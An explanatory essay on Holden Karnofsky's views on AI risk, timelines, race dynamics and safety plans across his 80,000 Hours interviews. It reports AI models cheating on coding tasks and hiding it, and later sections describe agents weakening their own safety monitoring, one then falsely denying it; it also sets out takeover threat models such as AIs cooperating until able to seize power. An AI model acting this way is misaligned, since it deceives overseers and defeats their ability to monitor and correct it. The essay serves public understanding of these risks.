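# Holden Karnofsky's views on AI in his 80,000 Hours interviews, 2018–2025

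## Karnofsky and the five interviews

Holden Karnofsky is an American grantmaker and writer who works at the AI company Anthropic. Before that, he helped found GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two central institutions of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Between 2018 and 2025, he gave five long interviews to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The interviews repeatedly discuss when very capable AI systems would arrive, what could go wrong, and what anyone should do about it.

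Karnofsky described his early career in the first interview, which Wiblin and Harris published in 2018 as *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*. He graduated from Harvard in 2003 and went into the hedge fund industry. He and a colleague, Elie Hassenfeld, wanted to give some of their earnings to charity but could not find out which charities helped the most people for the least money. Some of the charities they asked resented the question. In 2007 the two left to start GiveWell, which publishes detailed research on charities with strong evidence behind them. A few years later they met Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who wanted to give away billions of dollars within their lifetimes. Their work for the couple grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By early 2018 it was giving $100–200 million a year.

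Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, at first alone and later with Alexander Berger. In March 2023 he went on leave to work on AI risk directly. That summer he told Wiblin, in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), that the top of an organisation chart was not his "happy place". He left the foundation in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in early 2025.

| Episode | Date | His post at the time | Main subject |
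|---|---|---|---|
| #21 | Published 27 February 2018 | Executive director, Open Philanthropy | How a foundation should choose causes, with AI as one of them |
| #109 | August 2021 | Co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy | His "Most Important Century" essays |
| #110 | August 2021 | Co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy | Careers |
| #158 | Published 31 July 2023 | On leave from Open Philanthropy, still on its board | How AIs might take over, and a four-part plan against it |
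| #226 | Recorded 25 and 28 July 2025, published October 2025 | Employee of Anthropic | Projects that could make AI safer, and the case for working at an AI company |

Some of the five interviews are more useful than others for learning Karnofsky's views on AI. Open Philanthropy was hiring when #21 came out, and much of that episode is about grants and recruitment. Episode #109 covers the essay series, whose parts, as listed by 80,000 Hours, include forecasting advanced AI. Episode #110 is mostly about which career skills to build when nobody can predict the jobs. Episode #226 came out three months after it was recorded, so it gives his views as of July 2025.

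### From critic to funder

Karnofsky first encountered the idea that AI might be dangerous in 2007, through people close to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit built around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. However, he did not think the Institute was a good place to donate.

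In 2012 he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He restated the Institute's argument roughly as follows. Within 20 to 100 years someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. It will pursue some goal, and nobody will be able to stop it. Almost any goal would be fatal to humanity, because what humans value is a tiny part of what is possible. So the urgent task is to develop a theory of how to give the machine a "Friendly" goal.

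Karnofsky's first objection was that such a theory would not prevent a catastrophe. Even if a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the Institute's argument that its machine was safe, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because the plan risked the world on a complex theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

His second objection was that the Institute had ignored the possibility of building a very intelligent "tool" instead of an "agent". Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result and leaves the choice to the user, as Google Maps does when it proposes a route. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily be made to, and that a very intelligent tool would be far safer than a very intelligent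 agent.

He also strongly criticised the Institute as an organisation, and he rejected an argument he often heard from its supporters, that with stakes so high even an infinitesimal chance of being right would justify a donation. Yet in the same essay he called reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He did not dismiss AI risk either, and was more pessimistic than the Institute about whether a machine built to its plan would be safe.

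Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also from 2016, gives a fuller account. He had held back because so few people with relevant expertise shared the Institute's worry, and he had assumed that the experts had good counterarguments but could not be bothered to state them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning, and it began to look as if their colleagues had not thought about the matter, or kept quiet for fear of seeming unserious.

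Karnofsky skimmed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) before its release and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not impress him, and none of the researchers he came across used his own tool-and-agent argument. Reports from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden rebuttal did not exist and that the question belonged to no academic field.

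The 2012 essay supports this account, but its emphasis is different. Looking back, Karnofsky gave most weight to the experts' silence, whereas in 2012 he sounded surer of his own reasoning. He wrote then that he had long attributed his doubts to his lack of expertise but no longer did.

Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because of evidence about people, including who had thought about the danger, who had not, and how they reacted to a book. Such evidence can remove a reason for doubt without showing that the danger is real. A technical consideration also played a part. He had come to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make agents easier to build than tools, and that modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. He also mentioned sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with close ties to the people who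 had first made these arguments, but judged this a minor influence. In the write-up for Open Philanthropy, he called his reasons "far from conclusive" and said he would not necessarily consider readers unreasonable if they remained unpersuaded.

### How a funder reasons about a 10% chance

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria, which Karnofsky explained in #21. A cause should be important, so that success would help a great many people a great deal. It should also be neglected, because extra money does more where little has been spent, and tractable, meaning there is a realistic way to make progress. The staff listed dozens of candidates, from asteroids to pandemics, talked to a few experts about each, read a few papers and scored the results. AI risk did very well on the first two criteria, but Karnofsky said he was "a little bit less sure" about the third.

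Besides these criteria, he had an attitude to failure that he called hits-based giving. Like a venture capitalist, a funder backs ten projects, expecting perhaps nine to fail and the tenth to succeed well enough to justify backing all ten. In an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, he compared two grants of $1 million. The first is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, while the second has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He regarded them as equally good because each prevents 500 deaths in expectation. His favourite precedents were the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early work on the contraceptive pill. He conceded that such a list might suffer from survivorship bias, since few people write up the failures.

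The bet Karnofsky wanted to make in AI concerned *transformative AI*, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It need not match humans at everything. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose experiments and greatly speed up research would probably be enough. Karnofsky saw two main ways it could go badly. *Misalignment* means that an AI system has aims its makers did not intend. In 2018 he called the resulting danger "accident risk", and imagined a system told to maximise the money in a bank account that finds clever, illegal and harmful ways to do so. *Misuse* means that the system does what its users want, and they want to do great harm or seize power.

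Karnofsky thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, which is more than enough to act on under hits-based giving. It is also far higher than the infinitesimal chance he had refused to act on in 2012. That difference mattered to him. In 2016 he noted that the more careful people who worried about AI argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, and did not rely on the size of the stakes alone.

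But the 10% is only one factor in the calculation. In an invented example, a foundation spends $100 million, and if transformative AI arrives in time, the money has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a disaster that would kill a billion people. The expected result is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000, or 10,000 lives saved, at $10,000 each. That is somewhat worse than GiveWell's best charities, which it estimated in 2018 could avert an infant's death for a few thousand dollars. If the second probability were 1 in 1,000, the cost would fall to $1,000 a life, making the grant more cost-effective than those charities. The case therefore depends as heavily on tractability as on the forecast, but Karnofsky gave no number for tractability. Instead, he argued by analogy with academic fields that philanthropists had helped create, such as geriatrics, and said that a world with hundreds or thousands of AI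 safety experts would cope better than one with a handful.

Following arithmetic like this to the end might mean giving the entire budget to AI. Karnofsky rejected that and divided the money between "worldviews", sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a different kind of giving. In 2018 Open Philanthropy named three that it found especially salient: one that values the long-term future above all, one concerned with people in the nearer term, and one that also gives weight to animals.

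His example in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) was chickens. He estimated that a malaria charity saved a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against battery cages bought the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for one cent. The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times better if the two are valued equally, and worthless if hens do not matter. Research into charities cannot settle how much hens matter, and he did not want to base everything on his best guess.

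He also had a mathematical argument for spreading the budget across worldviews. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good under each of nine and 5 units under the best. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview then yields 10 units, while splitting it evenly yields 9 + 5 = 14.

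The result depends on that factor of five. On the same assumptions, concentration is better once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and people who put the long-term future first tend to claim a far larger advantage than that. Karnofsky granted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would defeat the argument, but all things considered he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable in value, a judgement he admitted was hard to model formally. In #21, Wiblin also challenged the choice of these three groups, asking why each future century did not get its own share. Karnofsky agreed that the idea of a worldview was fuzzy and that intuition and practical convenience had shaped the list. He still defended the split in #158, arguing that anyone who wanted him to abandon good opportunities to help animals or poor people had to make the case for doing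 so. By then he was spending his own working time on AI, which is consistent with the split because a foundation with billions runs into diminishing returns that mostly don't apply to one person's working week.

### Money and marriage

Both men had interests to declare. In 2018 Wiblin told listeners that Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and said he did not think this had affected the interview. In 2023 he named Open Philanthropy as the biggest supporter of 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky described the trouble with such arrangements in #21, when he repeated a joke among philanthropists that once you have money to give away, you never again tell a bad joke. Wiblin does challenge Karnofsky, for example over the worldviews, but the two share many premises, and some of these go unquestioned.

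Karnofsky's weightier interest is in Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and a co-founder. He raised this himself in 2023, before explaining what good a careful AI company might do, and told listeners to "take that for what it's worth". Two years later he worked there. In its introduction to #226, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, 80,000 Hours writes that the marriage gives him a big financial stake in the company's success and made it impossible for him to be seen as independent wherever he worked. This is a fair reason why taking the job did little damage to his credibility. It doesn't settle whether the stake biases his judgement, which Wiblin asked him about late in the interview.

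In his 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky had already declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. The people whose advice he valued most were often his friends, and a rule against listening to them could deprive the foundation of its best ideas. He accepted that close ties brought a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity, and listed four remedies: disclose the tie, look for the strongest counterarguments, ask how the relationship might distort the picture, and consult people who do not have it. He has plainly disclosed his own ties, but it falls to others to consult people who do not share them.

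The discount should be heaviest on the judgements in #226 that favour his employer and are hard to check, such as his views that the world would be worse off if Anthropic left the race and that an AI company is the best workplace for many people who worry about AI. It should be light on his belief that AI is dangerous, which he had reached by 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. Some of what he said in 2025 even seems to go against the company's interests. He wanted AI progress to be slower, and he thought the risk could not become low unless governments played an important part. These remarks deserve some extra credit, but less than they would from an employee of another firm, because Anthropic presents itself as the AI company that takes the danger seriously.

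## When advanced AI would arrive, how fast, and whether it could be slowed

Karnofsky told Wiblin in February 2018 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but acknowledged that little work supported the estimate. In the interview, which Wiblin and Harris published, he said it came from conversations with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and some internal analysis, and that he did not think the foundation had done "a wonderful job on it". He did not think anyone else had worked through all the arguments either.

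Some of the best evidence Karnofsky knew of came from surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would reach human level. He distrusted these surveys because AI researchers spend their careers getting today's algorithms to do new things on today's hardware. Forecasting raises other questions, such as how much computing a brain does and when anyone will have the hardware to run something like a mouse, a monkey or a human. Karnofsky said that nobody had made such questions their life's work, and he wanted to hire someone who would.

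Wiblin had suspected that the problem was too uncertain for that. Karnofsky thought it was a decent objection that nobody had ever predicted technology well 20 years ahead, but he had a contractor scoring old forecasts to check whether this was true. He also distinguished knowing the future from being well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about nine times in ten when 90% confident, and about half the time when 50% confident. His example was the Slate Star Codex blogger, who each year put probabilities on elections and wars without being an expert on them. Karnofsky said it would be ridiculous to announce that transformative AI would arrive on 12 February 2031, but he would take a carefully considered spread of probabilities seriously.

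Calibration only shows over many forecasts, and this was one. It also gave only a minimum probability, so it would fit either an arrival in 2030 or no arrival by 2038. The forecast is easier to judge by comparing it with what better-informed people later came to believe.

### The Most Important Century

By August 2021, Open Philanthropy had spent about two years turning its informal reasoning about AI into technical reports that sceptics could criticise. Karnofsky drew on these reports for his essay series "The Most Important Century", which he summarised in three claims in episode #109.

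Karnofsky began with the distant future, in which humanity could build a stable civilisation that spans the galaxy and consists largely of "digital people", meaning computer simulations of human minds. Digital people could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and live wherever there was metal and energy to build computers. He expected many people to find this plausible if humanity had 100,000 years to get there.

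He then claimed that it might take far less time. He imagined an AI system that does everything human scientists and engineers do to advance technology, and called it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). Training the first such system might cost $100 billion, but running a copy would cost far less. AlphaGo, for example, needed an enormous number of practice games to master the board game Go but could then play cheaply. So whoever could afford to train one automated scientist could also afford to run many copies, which could work on making the next ones cheaper. Progress that would otherwise take 100,000 years might then take ten years, or one.

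The last claim was that AI could bring this about within the century. He relied on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when developers could afford to train a very capable AI by comparing the computation it would need with the computation brains perform. In 2021, Karnofsky said, nobody had trained a model with even 1% of the computing power of a human brain, and the largest were only coming within range of a mouse's. On Cotra's projections, developers would be able to afford much more than a brain-sized model this century, and by late in the century they might afford as much computation as all the brains in evolutionary history had performed. Karnofsky admitted that the projections were a simple curve that someone ought to improve.

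He cited the surveys again, this time as support, but noted that researchers gave much later dates when the question was worded differently. He said the methods together pointed to this century, and tended to point to well before its end. He accepted that others could reasonably choose different numbers, but found it hard to accept putting the chance of such a momentous century below about 10%. That was the lowest estimate he thought a reasonable critic could give for the whole century, so it isn't comparable with the 2018 figure, which was a minimum for his own forecast over 20 years.

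### What the growth sum proves

Much of the series was about the burden of proof. Karnofsky had long felt that a claim this strange needed extraordinary evidence, but he now argued that ordinary life was already strange. *This Can't Go On* points out that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for generations, which is close to the fastest growth in history and cannot last.

If the economy kept growing at 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size (1.02^8,200). Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and even at the speed of light nobody could get far outside it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

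Some readers saw little reason to care about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replied that he tries to see the world as an observer billions of years old would, for whom present growth has only just begun. Others objected that human creativity could keep making life better without using more material. *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* tries to answer them. Karnofsky told Wiblin that a civilisation able to pack so much value into an atom would be very strange, and that its members would hardly be walking around in bodies like ours. That is a fair reply if he meant to show that the future cannot be like the present but slightly richer forever.

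But the calculation shows only that 2% growth must end, unless value can grow almost without limit on a fixed stock of matter. It gives no reason to think that AI will end this growth, or that it will end soon. Growth could fade gradually over the next few centuries, or civilisation could collapse. Karnofsky answered that this would be remarkable too, because people alive now would be living at the tail end of the fastest growth there would ever be. That is true, but an era can be remarkable without producing transformative AI.

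Karnofsky said that growth of 2% a year would do nothing very dramatic by 2100 and would make the economy about four times as large. Wiblin calculated a factor of seven during the interview, but Karnofsky's guess was closer. Growth of 2% a year over 79 years would make the economy about 4.8 times as large, and a factor of seven would require growth of about 2.5%.

Growth has to accelerate for the century to be as wild as Karnofsky suggested. He had asked David Roodman, who wrote one of the reports, to project all of economic history forward without considering AI, and Roodman's curve went to infinity before 2100. An economy can't become infinitely large, so the curve implies growth that accelerates until it hits some limit. The projection also depends on the steady growth of recent generations being a temporary slowdown, which is the point in dispute. Karnofsky said he was not confident that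 acceleration would resume. The case for this century therefore depends on the forecasts about AI, and the projection mainly makes them sound less absurd.

He listed several ways those forecasts could fail. The brain might do far more computing than his colleagues estimated, or chips might stop getting cheaper. AI might need new kinds of algorithms that a few decades of work would not produce. Science might have few transformative discoveries left to make. Society might decide that it never wanted the technology and regulate it "to death". He also said that if honeybees turned out to be good at something the big AI models could not come close to doing, he would suspect that the comparison with brains had missed something big.

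### Even odds on an explosion

In episode #226, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky named AI R&D automation as the threshold to watch for judging how close the danger was. He meant the point at which AI systems match human researchers, one for one, at improving AI. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he thought the world had not reached it. As long as AIs could not do research as well as a good human team, even with plenty of resources and help, he found it very hard to imagine them taking over the world.

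Karnofsky chose AI research over other fields partly because it is easier to measure. To learn whether AIs can do robotics research, someone would have to keep trying hard to make them succeed at it, and he knew of nobody who did. AI companies try every day to get AIs to do AI research. He also thought AI research was the most likely early warning that AIs could do research in general, and that automating it could set off a capabilities explosion, in which several years' worth of AI progress happens in months.

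He put the chance that such an explosion would follow within six to twelve months of AI systems reaching the threshold at 50%. A few minutes later he gave the same odds for "some kind of godlike superhuman intelligence within a year". The second outcome ought to be less likely, because several years of progress at the pace of the early 2020s would be enormous but might stop well short of anything godlike. Giving both the same odds suggests that he said "50/50" more because he was evenly torn between the arguments than because he had calculated it.

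Karnofsky imagines an AI company with hundreds of researchers that acquires a million copies of its best couple of dozen, all thinking faster than the originals. One objection is that this would change little, because researchers need chips to run experiments and train models, and the company would have no more chips than before. Karnofsky replied that companies clearly believe one more top researcher would speed them up, citing the "crazy offers" Meta was making to recruit them. He added that a company with plenty of talent but too few chips would reorganise and look for improvements that need little computing.

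The hiring evidence shows that one more excellent researcher is valuable when a company has a few dozen, but it tells us little about the value of the millionth. Suppose the number of researchers rises 10,000-fold while the chips stay the same. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, it increases 100-fold. If it rises only with the tenth root, it increases about two and a half times, which is probably too little for an explosion. Nobody has measured that relationship at anything like this scale. Karnofsky was sure that progress would accelerate, but conceded that the shortage of chips might become the limiting factor after some amount of improvement.

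Wiblin also objected that technological progress has, if anything, slowed over the past 50 years, even though the world now has far more human researchers. Karnofsky agreed that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Galileo could learn basic physics by rolling balls down a slope, whereas today's physicists need giant colliders. But he expected AI to add far more researchers than the past 50 years did, enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. This explains how progress could jump, but an explosion has to keep going, and the faster it goes, the sooner the easy discoveries run out. Whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner is still an open question, so his even odds seem about right.

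In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading about a quarter of the work also falls short of the threshold of matching researchers mind for mind, since Claude may have been given the easier work first. Even so, the increase took only six months. The estimate supports Karnofsky's view that AI research would be comparatively easy to track, though outsiders must trust the company's figures. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in October 2026. Code is only one part of progress, so that figure does not measure how much faster the models are improving.

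Informed people still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

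Erdil and Karnofsky may roughly agree on the chance of an explosion. Karnofsky's 50% assumes AI research has already been automated, while Erdil's 20% also accounts for the chance that it won't be. Setting aside differences of definition, the two estimates are consistent if AI research has about a 40% chance of being automated in time, because half of 40% is 20%. Both newer forecasts also make Karnofsky's 2018 figure of "at least 10%" look low. His 20-year window ends in 2038, only two years before Erdil's median date for full automation, which is a more demanding standard than transformative AI. "At least 10%" was safe as a lower bound, but probably much too cautious as a best guess.

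### Is the race a coordination problem?

If an explosion might follow within months of the threshold, it matters a lot whether anyone can slow down beforehand. Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that they all go slowly but speeds up because it would lose its place if it slowed alone. On this view, anyone who joins the race makes it worse.

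In #226 Karnofsky accepted the morality behind this. If the world would be better off when everyone who thinks as you do refrains from something, such as littering, you should refrain. He denied that AI was such a case. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Many of the people building AI do not want to slow down, even if others would. Some do not believe in the risks, and a few may regard a 10% chance of destroying the world as a fair price for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever.
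- Their choices do not depend on his, and are barely correlated with it. If Anthropic withdrew, they would be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.
- They would pick up most of the investment and much of the talent. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would therefore slow only slightly, mainly because fewer capable people would be working on it.

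Karnofsky concluded that a cautious person who stays in the AI race is not betraying a deal that others would have kept. He compared this person to someone fighting off tigers in the wilderness, who "didn't just defect in a prisoner's dilemma". This argument alone doesn't show that staying in the race does good. Karnofsky wanted AI to move more slowly, but he thought it would be bad on balance if cautious people withdrew. That judgment depends on what they can achieve inside the companies.

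Wiblin asked whether the remaining companies might feel less pressure and take a little more care if a leading rival dropped out. Karnofsky still expected most of the slowdown to come from the lost talent. Wiblin then suggested that the dilemma had been real earlier, when the field had OpenAI and DeepMind in 2019, with Anthropic joining in 2021, and the leaders of all three were anxious about what they were building. Karnofsky saw some merit in this, but thought that even then a withdrawal would have caused only a moderate delay. He also thought the delay would have been less useful, because people were not doing much with the extra time.

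Wiblin's last objection was that the leaders might be more frightened than they admitted, and glad to slow down if they could keep their relative positions. Karnofsky said he was reasonably well placed to know what the big players said in private, and this was not his understanding. He predicted that almost nothing would change if everyone suddenly said what they really thought. He said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone secretly wished to slow down, and very surprised if that described Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

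The argument is strong against the proposal that worried people should simply leave, but weaker as a description of the whole race. A race can be a coordination problem even if some players don't want a deal. If enough players do, a government can make the rest comply. Karnofsky said in the same interview that high assurance of safety would require everyone to follow the same rules.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

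Karnofsky's view of the other players could soon be checked against what they did. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and Karnofsky's brother-in-law, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him.

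Later events count partly against Karnofsky's view. He had singled out Musk as someone who surely did not want to slow down, and 14 months later Musk was publicly supporting a slowdown. The chief executives of three of the leading companies now said they wanted one, which is much closer to Wiblin's picture than to a field of people eager to race. However, Karnofsky was talking about what these men secretly thought in July 2025, and they may have changed their minds as AI grew more capable. Their support is also no evidence of what Zuckerberg or the Chinese developers want.

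A public call is easy to make, so it matters more whether anyone slowed. On 9 November, about two months after Amodei's call, Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had far more powerful models they had not released. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Holding back a release would not necessarily slow research, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

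So far, his prediction that candour would change almost nothing has held up better than his reading of what the leaders wanted. The leaders' conduct does not settle the larger dispute, because companies would ask for rules and keep racing until they got them whether they were caught in a prisoner's dilemma or insincere about caution. A better test would be whether they accept a rule that binds both them and their rivals.

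Amodei proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Among other measures, it would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop behind a capabilities explosion. If an explosion would otherwise run through four generations of models in a year, a wait before each would add eight to twelve months. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

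## What could go wrong, and how likely he thought it

In 2018 Karnofsky worried about two ways transformative AI could go badly, misuse and accidents. To explain misuse, he pointed to AlphaGo, which within a few months went from being unable to beat professional Go players to crushing all of them. If AI made a similar jump in science, he said in the interview Wiblin and Harris published, power could suddenly become concentrated in whichever state had that AI first. He compared this to the start of the Cold War, when a couple of countries were far ahead of everyone else in one branch of science. A state with such a lead might use it in ways most people would hate.

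The accidents Karnofsky had in mind begin with a badly specified goal. A programmer can define winning at Go exactly, and the system then finds creative ways to win. His other example, a bank balance, is just as easy to define, but most of what people want is vaguer. Nobody knows how to write "stop other AIs from mucking things up" as a formula, so a system can't learn it from rewards the way it learns Go.

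He also worried about how AI behaves in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can design an image that any person would call a dog but an AI labels an ostrich with complete confidence. A much more capable system that failed in this way might pursue the wrong goal very cleverly. His 10% estimate was for when transformative AI would arrive, not how likely it was to end badly.

### Takeover without superintelligence

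By July 2023 Karnofsky considered misaligned AI the biggest single risk, but he thought the speed of AI progress made it and the other risks so dangerous. If AI spent a decade just below human level, a decade at about that level and a decade slightly above it, he "wouldn't really be that worried", because people could adapt as they went. He feared the whole change might instead take months or a few years.

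In the 2023 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Karnofsky said the entire case for being extremely concerned about an AI takeover works even if AI never becomes smarter than the most capable humans. Many people dismiss the idea of a takeover because they doubt that any machine could be intelligent enough to outwit humanity, and he told them to forget about superintelligence.

As in his 2021 essays, the argument rests on copies of an AI system working to reduce the computing power that system needs. Each time they halve it, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Halving it three times would turn a billion copies into eight billion, about one for every person alive. Most of the thinking on Earth might then happen on computer chips. If the copies' values conflicted with human values, humans could lose control of the world even though no single AI was cleverer than the cleverest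 humans.

This argument avoids a long dispute about what superintelligence could do, but numbers alone don't win a conflict. The AI copies would also have to act together, and they might run at rival companies and want different things. In #226 Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be coordination problems like these. He also said that humans would start with most of the resources and would be defending their own ground, and he thought an opponent could overcome these advantages only with better technology. The argument is therefore stronger for AIs that can do research than for a large population of AIs that can only do office work.

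Wiblin suggested in 2023 that researchers could look for bad motives in weaker, less crafty systems. Karnofsky thought this would be very hard because of what he called the King Lear problem. Lear hands his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him best, and they turn on him once they have it. An AI system might likewise cooperate until it could take over. It can't take over during a test, so researchers can learn little from its good behaviour there about what it would do with real power.

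Karnofsky often heard from others who feared AI that misaligned AI would kill everyone and that aligned AI would solve the problem. He doubted the first claim. AIs that had taken over might leave the humans on Earth alone, since they would give up very little by sparing one planet if they were spreading through the galaxy. Their aims might also be only partly wrong. Natural selection shaped humans to have children, and although humans have invented birth control, many still want children.

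He disagreed "much more strongly" with the second half. If AI did exactly what its users wanted, whoever led the field or took the least care could gain enormous power, and that person might be a cruel head of state. Wiblin pointed out that some people use "aligned" for an AI that follows the right values, whatever its user wants. Karnofsky was not sure such an AI could exist. He meant an AI that does what its user would ask for if the user knew everything the AI knows, and he said some users would still ask for terrible things.

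Karnofsky was very uncertain how AI development would turn out. If developers just trained AIs on what looked good to them, he thought it "could totally go fine, and it could totally go disastrously". He found it strange how few people he knew believed both outcomes were possible.

### Success without dignity

In his post *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky wrote that he thought humanity might respond terribly to the dangers of AI and survive anyway. The title plays on Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity", which meant that humanity was doomed but should at least put up a good fight. In episode #226, Karnofsky compared his scenario to COVID. He believed that much of the policy response had been senseless or even harmful, but vaccines arrived quickly and greatly reduced the danger.

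As he told it to Wiblin in the interview published by 80,000 Hours, success would come about roughly like this:

1. Developers build AI systems of about human level. These have some aims that nobody intended, but they are not all bent on seizing power. Karnofsky compared them to people, many of whom would like to rule the world but settle for enjoying life and following the rules.
2. Relatively simple measures are enough to get useful work out of them, because they either don't want to take over or can't.
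3. Huge numbers of copies work on safety for some months before far more capable systems arrive.
4. Their research makes the later systems safer. It might also document the risks so well that governments act, let rivals verify each other's promises not to build unsafe AI, or detect dangerous AIs as antivirus software detects viruses.

The third step would supply far more labour than any human field could. If ten million copies worked at human speed for six months, they would do five million person-years of work, which would take a field of 1,000 human researchers 5,000 years. Even if companies assigned only 1% of the copies to safety, those copies would do 50,000 person-years of work, or 50 years' worth for the same 1,000 researchers. But discoveries may not keep pace with the hours worked. Copies of one system may share the same blind spots, and people would still have to judge which results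 to trust.

In 2023 Wiblin summed up the plan as asking "the agents that we don't trust to make themselves trustworthy". Karnofsky agreed there was a lot to hate about it but thought it could work.

The most doubtful premise is that the early systems will do this work honestly. If they sabotage it, five million person-years of work could leave people falsely confident in a dangerous successor. Karnofsky's case for trusting them relies on researcher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between AI that is merely misaligned and AI that is also power-seeking. He thought the AIs of July 2025 were plainly misaligned. For example, they cheated on coding tasks and disguised it. But he had not seen them try to set up copies that nobody could shut down, or move money into their own accounts.

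He thought this was partly because companies trained AIs mostly by rewarding them for short tasks with clear results. He compared such a system to someone who has spent a whole career as a software engineer at one company. That person may have learned some office politics and a little cheating, but has probably not developed a desire to rule the world. A few years earlier he had expected companies to give AIs open-ended orders such as "make me money", wait a long time and reward whatever worked. That kind of training could teach AIs that deceiving people and gathering power lead to rewards.

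Wiblin objected that even short tasks could teach an AI to deceive people whenever it could get away with it. Karnofsky granted that nobody knew how such habits would generalise. He also thought there was a high chance that companies would later train AIs in ways that do encourage power-seeking. He hoped that by then automated researchers would already be helping to make such training safe, and his scenario depends on this.

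Later evidence is less reassuring. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. This is far from a bid for power, but monitoring is one of the simple measures that are supposed to make the early systems useful.

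As Karnofsky understood them, Yudkowsky and those who share his pessimism expect any very capable AI to pursue some goal ruthlessly, so that one with almost perfect aims would be as deadly as one with bad aims. He had tried hard to understand why they believed this and failed. Capable humans did not seem to him to be like that, and he said he didn't really know what he wanted himself.

Wiblin also objected that the scenario sounded unlikely even if the early AIs behaved well. People could still misuse them or seize power with them, new inventions could bring new dangers, and the AIs themselves might suffer. If there are five such dangers, all independent, and humanity has an 80% chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

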